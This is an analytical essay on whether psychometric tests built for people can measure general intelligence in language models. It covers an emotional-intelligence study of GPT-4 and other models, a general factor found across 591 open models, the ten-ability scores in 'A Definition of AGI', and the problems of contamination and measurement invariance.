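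Software agents are a less clear case, because an agent that runs a program, reads the error and tries again is getting feedback from something other than human writing. In 2023 Liu expected this kind of feedback to free AI from the limits of what people know, through a cycle of learning, feedback and self-improvement. He has also left open whether a computer system counts as part of the "real world" in his 2026 sense.

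There is more agreement about robots. In June 2026 Huang told 智东西 that companies could already use AI for specific jobs such as carrying and grasping, typically by combining separate models for vision, language and action. A robot that can cope anywhere, as a person does, needs a single internal model of how the world works, and he thought work on this was at an early stage. He expected robots to reach human level in everyday work within two or three years if researchers could solve the problems of physical common sense and energy use.

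Huang and Liu disagree about how to reach AGI. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang says the path has been found. His academy's Emu3 model extends next-token prediction, the method behind language models, from text to images, and the same framework can also control robots. At about the same time, Liu was looking to the mouse brain. Huang's forecast is for 2028 or 2029. If robots trained this way can then do a day's ordinary work in unfamiliar places, Liu's claim that AGI does not lie in large models will have failed by his own criterion of dealing with the real world.

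## Can tests made for people measure general intelligence in a machine?

Liu's laboratory gave language models a psychological test in 2023, the year he said that ChatGPT had lit the spark of AGI. In *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), with Liu as corresponding author, measured how well people and models understand what someone feels in a social situation. The introduction mentions that GPT-4 had beaten 99% of people on a text-based IQ test and compares this to "the elite MENSA level of general intelligence". Liu has rarely put his name to a text that applies "general intelligence" in its psychometric sense to a machine, and this remark is about an IQ score, not a claim that GPT-4 was AGI.

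### Forty stories

Each of the test's 40 items tells a short story and lists four emotions. In one, Wang's model aeroplane falls from the sky a minute after take-off, and when she inspects it she finds a part she could improve. The test-taker divides ten points among "expectant", "excited", "joyful" and "frustrated". The researchers did not decide on a right answer themselves. They gave the test to 541 university students, with an average age of 22, and used the students' mean answer as the standard. For the aeroplane it was 3.56, 3.09, 1.78 and 1.57. The score on an item is the distance from that standard:

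distance = √[(a₁ − m₁)² + (a₂ − m₂)² + (a₃ − m₃)² + (a₄ − m₄)²]

Here the *a*s are the test-taker's points and the *m*s are the students' means. A smaller distance from the standard is better. An answer of 3, 3, 2, 2 has a distance of 0.74, while giving all ten points to frustration has a distance of 9.82.

The students' average distance was 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.822. GPT-4's was 1.89, about 1.1 standard deviations better. Wang and colleagues put GPT-4's "emotional quotient" (EQ) at 117, higher than 89% of the students. The EQ scale, like that of an IQ test, has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

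Some evidence suggests that the test works. Its reliability is 0.94 out of 1, and three experts known for their emotional intelligence each beat at least 73% of the students. But the scoring favors answers close to a crowd's average. A test-taker who ignored the aeroplane story and gave every emotion 2.5 points would be only 1.69 from the standard. Doing the same on the other sample item, about an aunt with cancer, would give a distance of 1.12. The students' average distance was at least 2.19 on every item, so this method beats the average student on both. It may not do as well on the remaining 38 stories. Still, a model trained on the writing of millions of people might do well partly because its answers are close to the average.

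Wang and colleagues also asked whether the models reached their scores the way people do. They correlated each test-taker's 40 distances with the students' average distances. A high correlation means that a model does poorly on the same stories as people do.

| Model | Parameters | EQ | Students with a lower EQ | Similarity to the human pattern | Students with a less typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
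| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 117 | 89% | 0.28 | 67% |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 105 | 59% | −0.02 | 10% |
| Alpaca | 13 billion | 104 | 56% | 0.03 | 15% |
| Babbage | 3 billion | 100 | 44% | −0.12 | 4% |
| DaVinci | 175 billion | 87 | 18% | 0.41 | 91% |
| Koala | 13 billion | 83 | 13% | 0.43 | 93% |

Vicuna and Alpaca scored slightly above the human average but with patterns unlike the typical human one, while Koala scored below average with a more human-like pattern. Wang and colleagues concluded that models such as Vicuna probably used a mechanism qualitatively different from ours. The evidence for this is thin, because their cut-off was only one standard deviation below the average similarity among the students. Since 15% of the students were less typical than Alpaca, the same rule would imply that roughly one student in seven used a non-human mechanism. Comparing patterns is still useful, because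 two test-takers can get the same total for very different reasons.

According to the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a later test, EQ-Bench, replaced the crowd's average with reference answers chosen by experts and no longer made the points add up to a fixed total. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, five established tests whose correct answers come from experts or from theories of emotion. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. Crowd scoring alone therefore does not explain the high scores of 2023.

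A model that gives the best answer on a test may not behave well in a conversation. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the models best at perceiving emotions often failed to stay empathetic as an exchange went on. Psychologists can often use one part of a person's ability as a rough guide to the rest, but this result suggests that they should not assume they can do the same with a model.

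### Tests inside a virtual community

*Integration of cognitive tasks into artificial general intelligence test for large models* (Qu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader proposal. One of its thirteen authors is named Jia Liu, but the name is common, so the proposal can't be treated as Liu's own standard for AGI without confirming that he is the same person. His Tsinghua staff page lists the emotion study but not this paper. However, the page's publication list stops in 2023, so the omission doesn't show whether he was an author.

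Qu and colleagues propose a battery of tests for crystallised, fluid, social and embodied intelligence. The first two correspond roughly to comprehension-knowledge and fluid reasoning in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They describe social intelligence as understanding and adapting to social situations, and embodied intelligence as the ability to interact with a physical environment. They would build tests from human psychology into an immersive virtual community and make the tasks harder as models improve. This community could show whether a model uses its abilities together, which separate written tests cannot show.

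Qu and colleagues also warn testers that a model may pass a test without having the ability, for instance because it has seen the answers (a false positive), or fail despite having the ability (a false negative). Klein and Kovacs (2024), in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, found what look like false negatives. ChatGPT and Bing did better than about 95% of people on a vocabulary test, yet they gave different answers to 42% of the questions that came up more than once. Sometimes they gave an answer that was not among the options, although they had answered the same question correctly in another session. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* suggests that GPT models may be able to work out what someone is thinking but not do so unprompted when a situation is uncertain, which would be another source of error.

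### A common factor in 591 models

None of these tests shows whether machines have anything like g, because that requires comparing scores across a population of them. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took the results of 3,862 models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near copies, which left 591 models. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

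The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people. Mathematics had the highest loading on that factor, at 0.96. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

The high figures are partly due to the choice of tests. Scores on European history and American history correlated at 0.97, so the two were almost the same test for these models. None of the tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Long tests also give more reliable scores, which raises correlations, though the six shortest tests still had an average correlation of 0.63. Many models also descend from the same few originals, so they could share strengths. Ilić and Gignac tried three ways of removing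 near copies and got very similar results each time.

They also partly support Liu's claim about size. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, and climbed slowly from 30 to 80 billion. But about 70% of the variation in the general factor is left to other things, such as training data and design. In the emotion test from Liu's own laboratory, the 3-billion-parameter Babbage scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter DaVinci.

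A strong factor across models does not show that any one of them is general. The median model in this population solved under 9% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. If every model had scored ten points higher on every test, the correlations and the factor would have stayed the same.

### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence, partly because the tests were narrow and partly because of an argument Gignac had made with Eva Szodorai earlier in 2024. Gignac and Szodorai define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to complete a *novel* standardised task. By that standard, a student who passes an exam she has already memorised shows achievement rather than intelligence. Since developers train language models on so much of what people have written, Gignac and Szodorai think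 there may be more evidence for artificial achievement than for artificial intelligence.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman suggested a way to separate the two in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts would write a new battery of IQ tests, and the computer could be tested at two levels. At the first, its programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the second, the computer would have to organise the information for itself, using only what its makers had already programmed. Ilić and Gignac think current models may have met the second standard to some extent, because developers know they should not train on the tests. But they add that the models still often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations.

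The distinction is one of degree, since no task is wholly new to anyone. Liu uses "intelligence" broadly enough that even pure achievement would count to some extent, but it would not answer his later complaint that AI only combines what it already has.

### Adding up ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* needs no population of models. Hendrycks and colleagues test a single system on ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means that the system matches a well-educated adult. In October 2025 they published these scores, in percentage points:

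| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The project's website still listed no newer model in August 2026, so 57% describes a system from 2025 and not the current best.

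The zero for storing memories shows how a sum differs from a common factor. Storage here means learning something from experience and keeping it, such as the name of a person the system met yesterday. If all models score zero, each loses ten points from its total, but a factor analysis would not detect the gap because the models would not differ on it. The sum is therefore better for judging whether a single machine has human breadth.

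A total score can hide a fatal weakness when the other scores are high. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* points out that the total is an arithmetic mean. With a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-5 would get zero.

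Storage, one of the abilities on this list, comes close to Liu's requirement that AI keep growing, at least if we read that as continual learning. The list leaves out physical skill, which Liu also requires. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded movement and touch to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors".

### Questions in the training data

If a model has read the test questions with their answers, its score is little evidence of its ability. The risk is serious for tests made for people, because psychologists often publish their questions, and Wang and colleagues put all 40 of their stories online. This contamination could also strengthen a common factor, because a developer who trained a model on many public benchmarks would raise its scores on all of them.

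To guard against memorised answers, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or replacing them with similar ones. They also define their abilities by kinds of task, so passing one fixed set of questions is not enough. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends private questions and an independent audit. Schlegel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that models did not simply memorise answers to the emotion tests. Models also beat people on two tests whose items are under copyright, and ChatGPT-4 wrote 105 new scenarios, 88% of which did not closely resemble any original. People found the new tests about as hard as the old ones. Copyright does not guarantee that the items stayed out of the training data, but a model that had only memorised answers could hardly have written usable new questions.

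### The same score, a different meaning

A harder problem is measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in two groups. In its simplest form,

score = τ + λ × ability + error

where τ is the score that someone with an ability of zero would get and λ is how much the score rises with ability. We can compare two groups only if τ and λ are the same for both. Suppose that on a vocabulary test τ is 20 for people and 50 for models, because models have read so many definitions, and λ is 0.6 for both. A score of 80 then implies a verbal ability of 100 in a person but only 50 in a model.

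No study described here has established invariance between people and language models, and Klein and Kovacs's results give a reason to doubt that it holds. A person who knows more words than most native speakers with a doctorate does not usually choose an answer that isn't among the options. Klein and Kovacs still consider adaptive vocabulary tests, which adjust their difficulty as they go, suitable for evaluating models critically.

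Researchers can answer much of the objection by claiming less. If a model solves an equation, they can say that it solved that equation, regardless of what the same result would imply about a person. They need invariance only to infer a wider ability from the score. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* proposes that test-makers first define the ability and its parts, and predict how performance should change when the task becomes harder or resources shrink. They could then check whether a model's results change as predicted. Wang and colleagues took a rough step in this direction by comparing response patterns.

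### One line or many

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that AI ability cannot be ranked on a single scale. GPT-5's profile is a good example. It scored 36 out of 40 (90%) on the first four abilities in the table and 21 out of 60 (35%) on the other six. A person who scored 70% on every ability would be far behind GPT-5 on the first four and far ahead on the other six. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten equally, but they admit that other weights could be reasonable.

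A single line can still rank some systems. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it comes out ahead however anyone weights them, as long as at least one of the seven on which it improved counts. The positive correlations found by Ilić and Gignac suggest that such agreement is common among models. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, go further and place dozens of combinations of model and thinking time on one scale, using 820 problems that each require several mental operations. They adapted a standard psychometric formula, which in its basic form is

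chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the problem and a (normally positive) how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones. Under this formula, a system with a higher θ has a better chance on *every* problem. That may be a fair approximation for models built in similar ways. It is plainly false for GPT-5 and a ten-year-old, who would lose to it at calculus but would remember yesterday's conversation.

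### Does AGI research need g?

Gignac and Szodorai would define AGI by the positive manifold. They think a machine need not reach human level to qualify, because people at every level of ability have general intelligence. Researchers could then measure how much general intelligence each system has and look for its causes. Ilić and Gignac add that a common factor justifies giving a model one overall score, and that comparing machines with people might teach psychologists about human intelligence.

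One objection to this definition is that most people who ask whether AGI has arrived want to know what a system can do, and a population of weak models could already meet it. Psychologists also need g more than engineers do. They cannot observe what makes people differ, so they infer g from test scores, whereas developers know a model's size and how much computing power went into training it. *A Definition of AGI* cites research showing that many AI abilities correlate strongly with that computing power. If computing power accounts for most of the common factor, researchers can study the cause directly, and g becomes a convenient summary of the results.
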